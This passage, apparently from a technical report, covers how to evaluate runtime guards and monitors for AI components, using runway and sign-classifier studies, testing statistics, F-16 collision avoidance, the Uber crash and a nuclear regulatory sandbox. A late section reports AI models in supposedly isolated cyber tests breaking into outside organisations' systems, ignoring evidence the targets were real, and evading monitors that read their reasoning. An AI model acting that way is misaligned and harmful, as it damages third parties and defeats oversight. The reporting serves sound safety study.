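Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York tried to predict how much bad conditions degrade a particular network's performance (*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, 2024). They started with 4,110 small photographs of German speed-limit signs, which an existing classifier read correctly 98% of the time. They combined five levels of haze with five levels of blur, including none of each, to produce 25 versions of every photograph, or 102,750 images in total.

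They then measured the classifier's accuracy on each of the 25 combinations and sorted them into three levels of risk. The car could drive normally if accuracy was at least 70%, had to limit its speed between 40% and 70%, and had to stop or hand over control below 40%. Fifteen combinations fell into the safest level, seven into the middle one and three into the worst. A second neural network, trained to recognise the level from a single image, was right for 92% of the test images.

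This is better than the 60% it would get by always choosing the safest level. But the test may have been too easy, because Vardal and colleagues shuffled the images before dividing them into training and test sets. The monitor could have trained on one version of a photograph and been tested on another.

The monitor also assesses the conditions rather than the classifier's answer, so the classifier may still misread up to 30% of the signs in conditions that the monitor correctly labels safe. The experiment involved no car, so it doesn't show whether that error rate is acceptable, which depends on what the car does with a misread sign. Vardal and colleagues acknowledge that different thresholds would change the balance between missed risks and false warnings.

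### Runway detection with and without monitors

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares three types of monitor on the same task, in which a neural network has to find the runway in an image taken from a landing aircraft. One monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the agreed range for a landing. Another measures four properties of the image, such as brightness, and rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images. The third checks activity near the end of the network and rejects patterns unlike those that accompany correct detections.

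The test used 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in the training images. The table gives the results per 1,000 images. Its last column, calculated from the other figures, is the number of wrong detections the system would catch if it rejected the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Wrong detections caught | Wrong detections missed | Correct detections rejected | Caught by rejecting at random |
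|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 0 |
| Position and angle | 46 | 156 | 159 | 41 |
| Image properties | 41 | 161 | 150 | 39 |
| Internal activity | 40 | 162 | 66 | 21 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 82 |

Using all three monitors cut the number of wrong detections that got through by almost half, but the monitors rejected 408 of every 1,000 images. Rejecting that many at random would have achieved most of the improvement. Of the 592 images the system still accepted, 18% were wrong, compared with 20% before.

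The monitor that reads the network's internal activity caught about twice as many errors as chance. The other two did barely better than chance, because they detect unusual conditions, and the network was often right in those conditions. Flagging them is still useful, because an aircraft outside the agreed range should not rely on the network even when the network happens to be right.

Dario and colleagues also tested two of the monitors on images to which they had added noise, fog, blur or glare. With noise, the image-properties monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting almost every image. At the mildest level of noise, the network had been right on 68% of them. With medium frosted blur, the network got 39% of the images wrong, and the monitor caught fewer than one in six of those errors.

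The internal-activity monitor, by contrast, caught only 6% of the errors under the heaviest noise, when the network was wrong 82% of the time. The monitor depends on the network's own processing, so the noise that caused the errors also disrupted the monitor. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out obviously abnormal images first and using the internal monitor on the rest. They also think the monitors reject too many correct detections for safety-critical use.

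None of these figures is an accident rate. A detection counted as correct only if it outlined the runway very accurately, so some that were counted as wrong may have been close enough to land by. An aircraft also takes many images during one approach, and one bad image may not matter if the next is good.

### From a wrong output to an accident

The same error can be harmless or fatal depending on what the system does next. Ferreira and colleagues contrast a car that mistakes a tree for a street lamp, which may not change how it drives, with one that misses a pedestrian. Counting wrong outputs can therefore exaggerate the danger, but it can also understate it. Ferreira and colleagues cite a comparison in which whole-system simulations revealed safety violations that tests on stored data had missed.

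Their review finds that most studies of monitors end when the monitor raises an alert. The usual recovery actions are to hand control back to a driver or brake hard, and neither is always safe. Some researchers have tried gentler responses. A program can remove haze from the image and run the network again, or a system that cannot tell a car from a lorry can label the object "vehicle". Each response needs its own test, since a network could also misread the cleaned-up image.

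Ferreira and colleagues do not think the research yet supports firm conclusions about which detection methods work. Experimental results conflict, and several methods that looked good in their developers' papers did poorly in a later comparison. Three of the five reviewers also worked on both the study of unfamiliar inputs and the runway experiment, so these criticisms are not independent. The runway figures do support them, however.

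A few experiments compare whole systems with and without a monitor. In one that the review describes, researchers ran the same simulated drives both ways and counted the failures the monitor prevented and its unnecessary interventions. Another compared the safety of a drone's emergency landing sites with and without monitoring. Ferreira and colleagues still regard the effect of perception errors on whole-system safety as an unsolved problem.

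The table compares the experiments described here. All used real neural networks, but ran them in simulators or on collections of images. Only Terrosi and colleagues kept the same guard and counted accidents across successive versions of the AI component.

| Study | Was the AI real? | Did a recovery action run? | Were missed demands counted? | Was the AI varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrosi and colleagues | Yes, in a simulated car | Yes, braking | Yes, as crashes | Yes, five stages of training |
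| Cofer | Yes, in a simulated aircraft | Yes, slowing or stopping | Yes, as runway exits | Different training images, but no comparison of the guard's success |
| He and colleagues; He and Schumann | Yes, in a simulated aircraft | Designed, but no results with and without it | No | Two networks in the later study |
| Guérin and colleagues | Yes, on sets of images | No | Yes, as undetected errors | Two designs of network |
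| Vardal and colleagues | Yes, on sets of images | No | Only as misjudged levels of risk | No |
| Dario and colleagues | Yes, on sets of images | Only rejection of the image | Yes, as undetected errors | No |

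## What an adequate experimental evaluation would require

Even the driving experiment by Terrosi and colleagues, which counted crashes with and without a guard, was too artificial for its figures to support an assurance case. An experiment meant to support a safety claim has to be designed from that claim, which determines what runs are needed.

### Before the first run

The claim must be numerical, such as that the coolant plant's vessel exceeds 350 °C less than once in 10,000 years. The engineers also choose a confidence level, say 95%, and decide in advance when to stop testing, because a team that stops as soon as the results look good will tend to overestimate the system's safety.

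Evaluators should decide what the results will be used for. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, surveyed 235 studies and concluded that finding failures, comparing versions and estimating risk need different kinds of evidence. Tests designed to find faults can give a poor estimate of how often a system fails. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could repair dozens of such faults and barely change the accident rate.

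The evaluation must also define the hazards and the operating domain. If rapid cooling can crack the vessel, the experiment has to count rapid coolings as well, or a guard that causes them by shutting down too often will look perfect. The domain covers the loads at which the plant runs and the sensor faults under which it is allowed to keep running.

The engineers then freeze the AI component and the guard, including every threshold, and log the version with each result. Adelard would also keep the training data and training process under control.

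The hardest part of the preparation is often estimating the distribution of situations, meaning how often each load, disturbance and fault occurs. Plant records are the best source, but they contain few faults, and faults are when the guard matters most. Adelard wants the data to cover accidents and failed sensors as well as the noise and drift of working ones. Engineers can estimate how often rare faults occur from maintenance records of similar equipment, and they should give a reason for each figure so that others can dispute it. They should specify the distribution of situations rather than of demands, because the AI component helps to determine which situations become demands.

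Evaluators also have to establish, without relying on the guard, which situations were dangerous. For the coolant experiment, they need a separate, calibrated thermometer and a rule fixed in advance, such as counting a demand whenever the vessel would exceed 350 °C if the guard did not act.

The words "would pass" are hard to apply once the guard acts. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes how to handle this for a monitor in a self-driving car. Later events show whether the monitor was right to let the car continue, but if it brakes, a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts then have to use a model to reconstruct what would otherwise have happened, and the accuracy of the reconstruction is limited by the accuracy of that model.

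For each run, the engineers record whether there was a demand, when the guard acted and the vessel's peak temperature. The peak temperature identifies late recoveries, in which the guard tripped but the vessel still passed 350 °C. It also shows how close the other runs came to that limit, since a peak of 340 °C leaves much more margin than one of 349.9 °C. Spurious interventions need a separate count. An assessor who knows only the total number of failures can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious.

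### Which runs to compare

A single set of runs with every component switched on gives an accident rate but does not explain it. Engineers need several sets, each with a different combination of components switched on, and all covering the same situations.

| Run | What it measures |
|---|---|
| AI component without the guard, in a simulator | How often it causes demands, and of what kind |
| AI component with the guard | Accidents, missed demands, late recoveries and spurious interventions |
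| Conventional controller with the same guard | Whether the AI component makes the plant more or less safe |
| Several versions of the AI component with the same guard | Whether the guard's success rate survives an update |
| Faults injected into shared sensors and power supplies | How the AI component and guard fail together |
| Guard recording but not acting | What it would have done, and whether the danger was real |

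Evaluators can easily forget to run the plant with a conventional controller as well. Without that run, they might accept a plant that overheats once in 200 years with its AI component, not knowing that it would overheat only once in 2,000 years with the old controller and the same guard.

Fault injection shows what happens when a fault occurs, but not how often the fault occurs. Suppose a steam leak makes both the AI component's thermometer and the guard's read 20 °C low. The original coolant guard trips at a reading of 330 °C, when the vessel is at 350 °C, and the temperature peaks at 366 °C. The engineers still need a figure for how often steam leaks happen.

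A guard that only records can be used safely in a simulator, or in a plant where another guard still provides protection. In the plant, the new guard can run alongside the old one for a year while engineers check every disagreement between them. This comparison is incomplete because once the old guard intervenes, the engineers cannot observe what would have happened without the intervention.

### Three million hours

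Testing the guard in natural operation is very slow if the AI component causes one demand per 1,000 hours. Showing at 95% confidence that the guard misses fewer than one demand in 1,000 requires 2,995 demands without a miss, which would take about 3 million hours, or 342 years. A hundred identical plants would need almost three and a half years, and nobody could update the AI component during that time.

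The result would also be modest. At one demand per 1,000 hours, or 8.76 a year, a guard that misses one demand in 1,000 allows an accident about every 114 years. To meet the 10,000-year target, a guard could miss at most one demand in 87,600, and showing that through natural operation would take about 30,000 years.

A better AI component needs the guard to intervene less often, so testers must wait longer to see the guard act. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* (2026), by DNV, a company that sells assurance services, makes the general point that standard testing can devote most of its resources to uneventful scenarios and still reveal little about how likely failure is.

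### Choosing the rare cases on purpose

A simulator can run many copies of the plant at once, and engineers can also choose what to simulate. In *importance sampling*, they make dangerous situations more common than in real life and then correct for having done so. Each result gets a weight:

*w* = natural probability of the situation ÷ probability with which the engineers sampled it.

The estimated accident probability is the sum of the weights of the runs that ended in an accident, divided by the total number of runs.

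Suppose a disturbance in the coolant supply occurs in 0.2% of hours, and the AI component causes a demand in 45% of those hours. It also causes about one demand per 10,000 ordinary hours. The overall rate is one demand per 1,000 hours. The engineers simulate equal numbers of disturbed and ordinary hours, so more than one simulated hour in five contains a demand. They reach 2,995 demands after about 13,300 hours instead of 3 million. Each disturbed hour has a weight of 0.2/50, or 0.004, and each ordinary hour a weight of 99.8/50, or 1.996.

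But a tenth of the real demands arise in ordinary hours, and the 13,300 simulated hours would on average contain less than one such demand. If one occurs and the guard misses it, that miss counts 499 times as much as a miss in a disturbed hour and dominates the estimate. If none occurs, the estimate omits a tenth of the demands. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies the method to rare outputs of language models, calls the same problem under-coverage. The engineers can also no longer use the figure of 2,995 directly, because it assumes demands in their natural proportions.

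Engineers can reduce the problem by dividing the operating domain into parts, estimating the failure probability in each, and adding the estimates, weighted by how often each part occurs. Every part that matters needs enough tests. If 99% of demands are slow temperature rises, 500 tests of slow rises without a miss show only that the guard misses fewer than 0.6% of them, however thoroughly the engineers have tested fast rises.

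Algorithms can also search for the dangerous region themselves and shift their sampling towards it. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate estimates of failure probabilities from one in 100 to one in 100,000 with fairly small samples, in numerical examples. Researchers have applied importance sampling to self-driving cars and aircraft collision avoidance, according to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026). An algorithm that finds one dangerous region can still miss another.

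### What engineers must show about the simulator

Running more simulations does not correct errors in the simulator. If the simulated vessel heats at 2 °C a second and the real one at 4 °C a second, a million runs will produce a precise but incorrect estimate.

Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish false confidence, where the system passes in simulation but fails in reality, from false alarms, where it fails in simulation but passes in reality. They want researchers to run the same scenarios in both settings and report how often each disagreement occurs. Almost all the studies they surveyed included some validation or measurement, but only 61 of the 235 combined different kinds of measure, such as sensor readings and safety outcomes. Even combining measures does not show whether a discrepancy changes a test's result. More realistic images may not affect how a car drives. A small timing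 error can change the result if the car barely stops in time.

The simulator therefore has to reproduce accurately whatever determines the outcome. For rain, *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) recommends checking the rain itself and its effect on perception instead of trusting the nominal rainfall setting. For robots, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) checks whether a simulator ranks controllers in the same order as reality and reproduces the conditions in which they fail. For a guarded system, the AI component and the guard must also fail in simulation in the same situations where they fail in reality, because matching their average failure rates is not enough.

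An invented example from Zhao and colleagues shows how testers might check a simulator against road data. Near misses occur in 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the two rates agree to within 2 percentage points, but the data give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises this to 91%. After the testers improve the simulator, the simulated rate is 2.9% and the check succeeds.

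Two percentage points is a generous tolerance for a rate of about 3%. The check is also weakest for rare accidents, where safety engineers need it most. If the true accident rate is one in 100,000, both samples will probably contain no accidents, and even a bad simulator may pass. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also want evidence about the simulator's physics and how its developers built it. But *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) finds that five existing approaches to judging simulators rely largely on what suppliers report about their own models. These approaches also assess each model separately, whereas a plant simulator may combine one company's pump model with another's vessel model.

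Simulation can reduce real testing without replacing it. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs some scenarios both in simulation and in the real world to measure how the results correlate, then uses many more simulated runs to make the real-world estimate more precise. With plentiful simulation, the number of real tests needed falls to about 1 − *ρ*² times the original number, where *ρ* is the correlation between simulated and real results. A correlation of 0.9 reduces 1,000 real tests to 190, but a correlation of 0.5 reduces them only to 750. The method estimates an average, and Luo and colleagues caution that rare extremes need separate attention.

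### Conservative Bayesian inference

The count of 2,995 tests does not take into account what the engineers know about the guard's design. Bayesian inference would use that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors could honestly supply one, but an assessor might be able to defend a single statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the guard misses at most one demand in 10,000".

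Many prior distributions fit that statement. *Conservative Bayesian inference* uses whichever of them gives the least confidence in the claim after the tests. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove that when the guard passes every test, this prior allows only two possibilities: the guard is as bad as the 90% statement allows, at exactly one in 10,000, or it is just bad enough to break the claim. Assuming a much worse guard would be less cautious, because such a guard would soon fail a test.

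Let *a* be the prior confidence, *ε* the failure probability in the assessor's statement and *p* the limit to prove. After *n* tests without a failure, the assessor can be at least this confident that the guard meets the limit:

*a*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*a*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)^*n*].

For the coolant guard, *a* is 0.9, *ε* is 1 in 10,000 and *p* is 1 in 1,000. A guard that fails with probability *ε* on each test would pass all 830 tests with probability 0.92, and one that fails with probability *p* would pass them all with probability 0.436. The two terms are 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.828 and 0.1 × 0.436 = 0.0436, so the confidence is 0.828/(0.828 + 0.0436), or 95%. The engineers need 830 tests instead of 2,995.

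Weaker prior evidence means more testing. An assessor who starts out 50% confident needs 3,270 tests, and one who starts out 10% confident needs 5,710. The same is true of self-driving cars. To claim with 95% confidence that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers do, a conventional calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues get 69 million if the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10% confident.

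A single failure greatly increases the number of tests needed. Suppose the assessor also believes that no such guard can do better than one miss in a million. If the coolant guard misses one demand and the engineers leave it unchanged, they need about 7,660 tests in total instead of 830. The least favourable prior now assigns the good guard a miss rate of one in a million, because a miss is least likely at that rate and so counts most heavily against the guard being good.

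The method is only as sound as the opening statement, and if the assessor has only that statement, testing can never justify a claim stronger than *ε*. The reasons for the statement must also be independent of the tests. Adelard's 2021 report for ONR considers the approach compatible with British nuclear principles, which allow evidence from comparable cases and require a margin for uncertainty. Unlike a thermometer with fixed logic, a learned guard usually cannot have a good record of comparable cases, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) says that nobody can expect self-driving software to be free of faults.

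### After an update

Adelard expects any change to the training data, the model or the training process to require complete revalidation of the trained model. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* makes assurance depend on revalidation, periodically or after particular events. Some results can remain valid, depending on what changed.

| Change | What it invalidates | What to repeat | What can stand |
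|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained AI component | The demand rate, the mix of demands and the guard's success rate | All runs with the AI component | Bench tests of the guard, if the worst possible demand is the same |
| New guard threshold or logic | Missed demands, late recoveries and spurious interventions | Bench tests and all runs with the guard | The demand rate without the guard |
| New shared sensor | Results that depend on its readings | Calibration, fault injection and runs of the whole system | Tests of the shutdown equipment |
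| Different mix of familiar conditions | The weights | The weighted calculation | Results within each condition |

Evidence from the old version has some value, but less than developers might hope. If the old version of the car has driven 69 million miles without a death and the developers are certain that an update is no worse, they need no more miles. According to the 2020 study by Zhao and colleagues, they need about 19 million more if they are 99% confident, and 170 million if they are 80% confident, which is more than twice what the original needed. The update can need more miles than the original because the assessor's strong opening belief, that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers, applied only to the old version. For the new one, the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is no worse.

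Operational evidence can also lose much of its value when an unchanged system moves to a new location. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old location replace only about 120 scenarios in the new one, even though adverse scenarios are rarer there.

### The coolant plant, and the targets beyond testing

For the coolant plant, the engineers would first test the guard on a bench at every heating rate up to the physical maximum, then fewer times with the real valves and pumps. They would run the AI component with and without the guard in a simulator checked against plant records, and compare the AI component with the old controller. They would also inject the steam leak. The new guard would then record alongside the old one before taking over.

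If a demand occurs once per 1,000 hours, the guard may miss only one demand in 87,600. Conservative Bayesian inference could support that claim with about 71,700 failure-free tests, which would take 16 months on one bench at ten minutes per test. But before testing, the assessor would have to be 90% confident that the guard misses at most one demand in a million. That confidence is hard to defend because British guidance advises against claiming a probability of common-cause failure below one in 100,000.

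Reducing the number of demands is more promising. If a better AI component or the mechanical stop cut them to one every ten years, a guard that misses one in 1,000 would meet the target. To demonstrate that miss rate, engineers would need 2,995 bench tests, which take three weeks. To demonstrate the demand rate, they would need about 30 years of simulated operation without a demand, which a hundred simulators running at normal speed could complete in 16 weeks. Each result would have 95% confidence, so the engineers could claim both together with 90% confidence, before allowing for errors in the simulator or the recovery equipment.

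Other targets are impractical to demonstrate by testing alone. Showing that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers would take about 27.5 billion miles of road testing without a death, and showing that an aircraft meets the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is just as impractical. A failure rate measured for a language model's filter may not stay accurate, because attackers adapt to the filter.

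## Evidence from operation, accidents and regulatory trials

Operating records can reveal hazards that testers overlooked, because nobody designs the demands that a guard meets in service. For example, a pilot faints, a driver looks at a phone, or someone leaves open a connection that everybody believes is closed. But the records are patchy, because people investigate crashes thoroughly and rarely record guard failures that had no consequences.

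### The F-16's ground collision guard

In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with a guard called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It is meant to stop a working aircraft from hitting the ground when the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. Such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

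The guard predicts the flight path from precise navigation data and the aircraft's performance, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot. This is runtime assurance with a human pilot in place of the AI component.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the system's design rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Putting collisions last makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. Suppose one version prevents 98% of crashes and pilots always leave it on. A more sensitive version prevents 99.9% when switched on, but it annoys pilots enough that they switch it off on one flight in ten. The sensitive version would then prevent only about 90% of crashes.

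To find out how early the guard could act, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. An automatic recovery that starts no earlier than this should not bother them. The *nuisance budget* is the time between that point and the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground. All the guard's errors have to fit within it. If the budget were 1.5 seconds and the aircraft were descending at 200 metres a second, errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the predicted pull-up could total at most 300 metres.

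*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) formalizes this idea by requiring at least one control input to reach its limit before the aircraft's closest approach to the ground. The guard acted too early if a gentler pull-up would have been enough.

### What a dozen saves can show

Lockheed Martin credits the guard with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because the two counts date from different times. Popular Science reports that two of the pilots lost consciousness over Nevada about six months apart. The guard acts so late that each save is good evidence that it was needed. If it acted earlier, there would be more doubt about whether the pilot would have recovered without it.

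The number of saves does not give a success rate because it leaves out the demands the guard missed. Even if the guard had faced exactly 12 demands and met them all, the formula for failure-free tests would let us conclude, with 95% confidence, only that it misses fewer than about 22% of demands. Lyons and colleagues report that its designers aimed for a system that would have prevented up to 98% of past accidents. To demonstrate a 98% success rate in service at the same confidence level, the guard would have to meet 149 demands in a row.

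In flight tests for a 2010 project, engineers carried out more than 2,000 automatic recoveries, according to Edwards Air Force Base. But the testers chose the situations they tested, which may not match those in real accidents.

Crashes can reveal failures that a list of saves omits. In December 2020, an F-16 without the collision avoidance system crashed into a forest in Michigan, killing its pilot, who had become disoriented at night while dealing with a navigation fault. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) explains why an older warning function did not help. It should have alerted the pilot when the aircraft was so low that a 4 g pull-up would barely clear the ground, but it relied on a radar on the aircraft's belly, which cannot measure height when the aircraft is at an extreme angle. The aircraft was outside the radar's working range throughout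 the dive, so the pilot would have received no warning.

An early warning might have been enough to recover the aircraft. At one point it was at 7,500 feet in a 45-degree dive, and an immediate 7 g pull-up would have taken about 2,000 feet of altitude. The guard failed because the conditions that required it to act also disabled its sensor, as with the camera-based guard in fog.

Auto GCAS might not have saved this pilot either, because it needs precise navigation data and the aircraft was not receiving satellite signals. The navigation system and Auto GCAS can also fail together. Another F-16, which crashed in South Korea, had a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after take-off, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that both were among the systems that soon failed.

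### If an AI component flew the aircraft

If an AI component replaced the pilot, the evidence about the aircraft's motion, the terrain map and the pull-up would still apply, but the evidence about demands would not, because the 98% figure comes from accidents involving human pilots. An AI component cannot lose consciousness, but it might misread a sensor or fly too low on every mission.

An AI component trained with the guard switched on could also learn to fly right up to the trigger point, because the guard would prevent the crashes from which it would otherwise learn to keep away. Lyons and colleagues worry about a similar effect in human pilots, who may fly more aggressively if they trust the system too much. The display makes this easier because it shows two arrows that move toward each other as the guard gets closer to acting.

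Returning control to an AI component could also be a problem. A pilot who fainted may wake up during the recovery, but an AI component with a faulty sensor may put the aircraft into another dive as soon as it regains control. The guard might have to keep control until someone or something has confirmed that the fault is gone.

With no pilot on board to be annoyed by early interventions, designers could more easily let the guard act sooner and leave more room for error, though unnecessary pull-ups would still disrupt missions.

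### The Uber accident in Arizona

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian despite having three possible guards: Uber's emergency braking, Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake and a human operator. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explained in its 2019 report why none of them prevented the collision.

Uber's software, which kept reclassifying the pedestrian, detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then withheld braking for one second, as designed. Uber had added this delay because of concerns about false alarms, to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because its design allowed hard braking only if that could prevent the collision altogether.

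At 43 miles an hour and about 23 metres from the pedestrian, the car could no longer stop in time. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would still have reduced the impact speed to roughly 15 miles an hour. With the delay, the car hit her at about 39.

The Volvo's own emergency brake could have guarded against failures of the AI software, but it was off because Uber disabled it whenever that software was driving. One reason was that the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the accident and found that the brake would have avoided the collision in 17 of them.

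The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was looking at a phone. The NTSB gave this distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and its failure to deal with operators' complacency among the contributing factors. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one.

A simple reaction test might not have revealed the problem, because someone who expects a hazard may brake promptly in a ten-minute test but miss a pedestrian after hours of uneventful driving. A realistic test of a human guard would have to include those hours and keep the operator from knowing when the demand will come.

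### Why disengagement counts are weak evidence

A *disengagement* occurs when a self-driving test car leaves automated mode because the technology has failed or the driver has to take over for safety. California has required companies to report disengagements, and people often compare companies by miles driven per disengagement.

Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles. Company A's cars get into 20 dangerous situations. Its drivers take over in all of them, and on 80 other occasions as a precaution, which makes 100 disengagements. Company B's cars get into 50 dangerous situations. Its drivers take over in 40 and miss ten, which end safely by luck. Company B reports 40 disengagements, so it appears two and a half times better by disengagement rate, although its cars are more dangerous and its drivers less reliable.

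A company can also improve its disengagement figure by choosing easier roads, or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which makes the tests more dangerous. The count does not reflect severity either. The NTSB's timeline shows that the Uber operator disengaged the system by taking the steering wheel about two hundredths of a second before the impact. In a simple count, that would be recorded the same way as a precautionary takeover on an empty road.

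Individual disengagement records are more useful than the total number of disengagements. Engineers can replay each disengagement in a simulator to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. They also need to examine a sample of driving without disengagements to look for missed demands, where intervention was needed but did not occur.

### Test environments that were not isolated

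AI companies test whether their models could carry out cyberattacks by giving them fictional targets in an isolated network. The isolation keeps the model from reaching a real system whatever it tries, just as a mechanical stop limits a coolant valve's movement whatever the controller commands. Companies often switch off other safeguards for these tests to measure what the model can do.

In July 2026, Anthropic found that some of its cybersecurity tests had not been isolated from the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests had left a connection open. Neither company knew about the connection,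 and the two affected organisations that Anthropic was able to reach had not known about the unauthorised access.

Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Such a check tests the guard and requires no knowledge of the model.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew much of that explanation in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which found that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written.

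Some of the new evidence came from rerunning the models from points within the incidents. When researchers made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, it kept taking harmful actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had originally stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real, which had seemed encouraging. In most reruns, however, it continued, which shows that a single good outcome in an operating record can be luck.

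Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors reliably detected the behaviour. Other monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. This is a common-cause failure in which the AI component's mistake carries over to the guard. A monitor that checked the network connection would not have depended on what the model wrote.

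Isolation can fail in other ways, and some tests do not use it. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a British government test in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions. Correcting the misconfiguration would have prevented Anthropic's incidents but not the unauthorised actions in the British test.

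### What the records leave out

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. The search missed a set of runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. The number of incidents a company reports therefore depends on how thoroughly it searches, and a company that had not searched would have reported none.

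The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure how likely a model is to attack a real system when it can. To estimate that, Anthropic would need to know in how many runs the model could reach such a system and had a reason to attack it.

Rates estimated from only a few accidents are also very uncertain. If a fleet has had one fatal accident, a standard 95% interval for the number expected over the same distance runs from about 0.025 to 5.6. The true rate could be 40 times lower than the observed rate, or more than five times higher. Investigating that accident can still be valuable, because one crash is enough to show that a braking delay is dangerous.

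Even a thorough investigation may lack data. The crash in Michigan damaged the F-16's flight recorder so badly that investigators had to reconstruct the flight partly from ground radar. In South Korea, investigators could not determine what caused the electrical failure.

Operators can reduce these gaps by recording both when the guard acted and how close the system came to danger. In the coolant plant, a log of every peak above 320 °C would show whether the margin was shrinking, even if the guard never tripped.

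### The British nuclear sandbox

Nuclear regulators have few records of AI in operation, so Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) worked through proposed uses with the companies that might adopt them. In this *regulatory sandbox*, which ran from September 2025 to March 2026, participants wrote mock assurance cases and looked for weaknesses. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes the two proposed uses, both of which involve AI components that do not keep learning in service.

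One system would inspect radiographs (X-ray-type images) of welds. One AI component looks for defects, and another decides which need action. A qualified radiographer reviews all the images with serious defects but only a sample of those the AI has cleared. The target, which is the current industry standard, is to detect at least 90% of serious defects with 95% confidence.

By the formula for failure-free tests, detecting 29 defective welds in a row would meet the target. But the human check would catch few of the remaining misses. Suppose 20 of 2,000 welds have serious defects and the AI component clears two of them by mistake. If the radiographer rechecks one cleared image in 20, the chance that the sample includes either of those two welds is only about 10%. The sample is more useful for detecting a general decline in the AI component's performance.

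The other application would help sort and handle nuclear waste. One version uses video to estimate how runny radioactive sludge is and advises an operator how far to fill a container. Another identifies particular items by sight, and a conventional radiation detector then checks them. The detector is an attractive guard because it measures the hazard directly and does not use a camera. However, if it checks only the items the AI component picks out, it cannot catch the ones the component misses. The component currently detects about 80% of the items it is meant to find, while the existing manual process has put no items in the wrong category.

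ONR says the wider system will often need protection against failures of the AI component. It wants people and AI components to have clearly defined roles, and users to know when they must intervene. It also asks for plans to deal with fatigue, excessive trust and the gradual loss of skills that people may need when the AI component is unavailable. When early reliability is uncertain, operators should start with strict controls and relax them only if experience shows they are unnecessary.

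Adelard expects complete revalidation after any change to the model or its training. ONR is more flexible and thinks an assessment of each change should determine how much validation to repeat. This would save work, but the assessment would have to detect small changes that alter which demands the guard faces.

Based on limited information, the project found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation. ONR later went further, announcing that the project had demonstrated that a wider range of AI uses can be pursued safely, but workshops and mock assurance cases cannot demonstrate this. The findings are not a formal regulatory position, and a separate team will assess any real application.

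### Handing control to an operator
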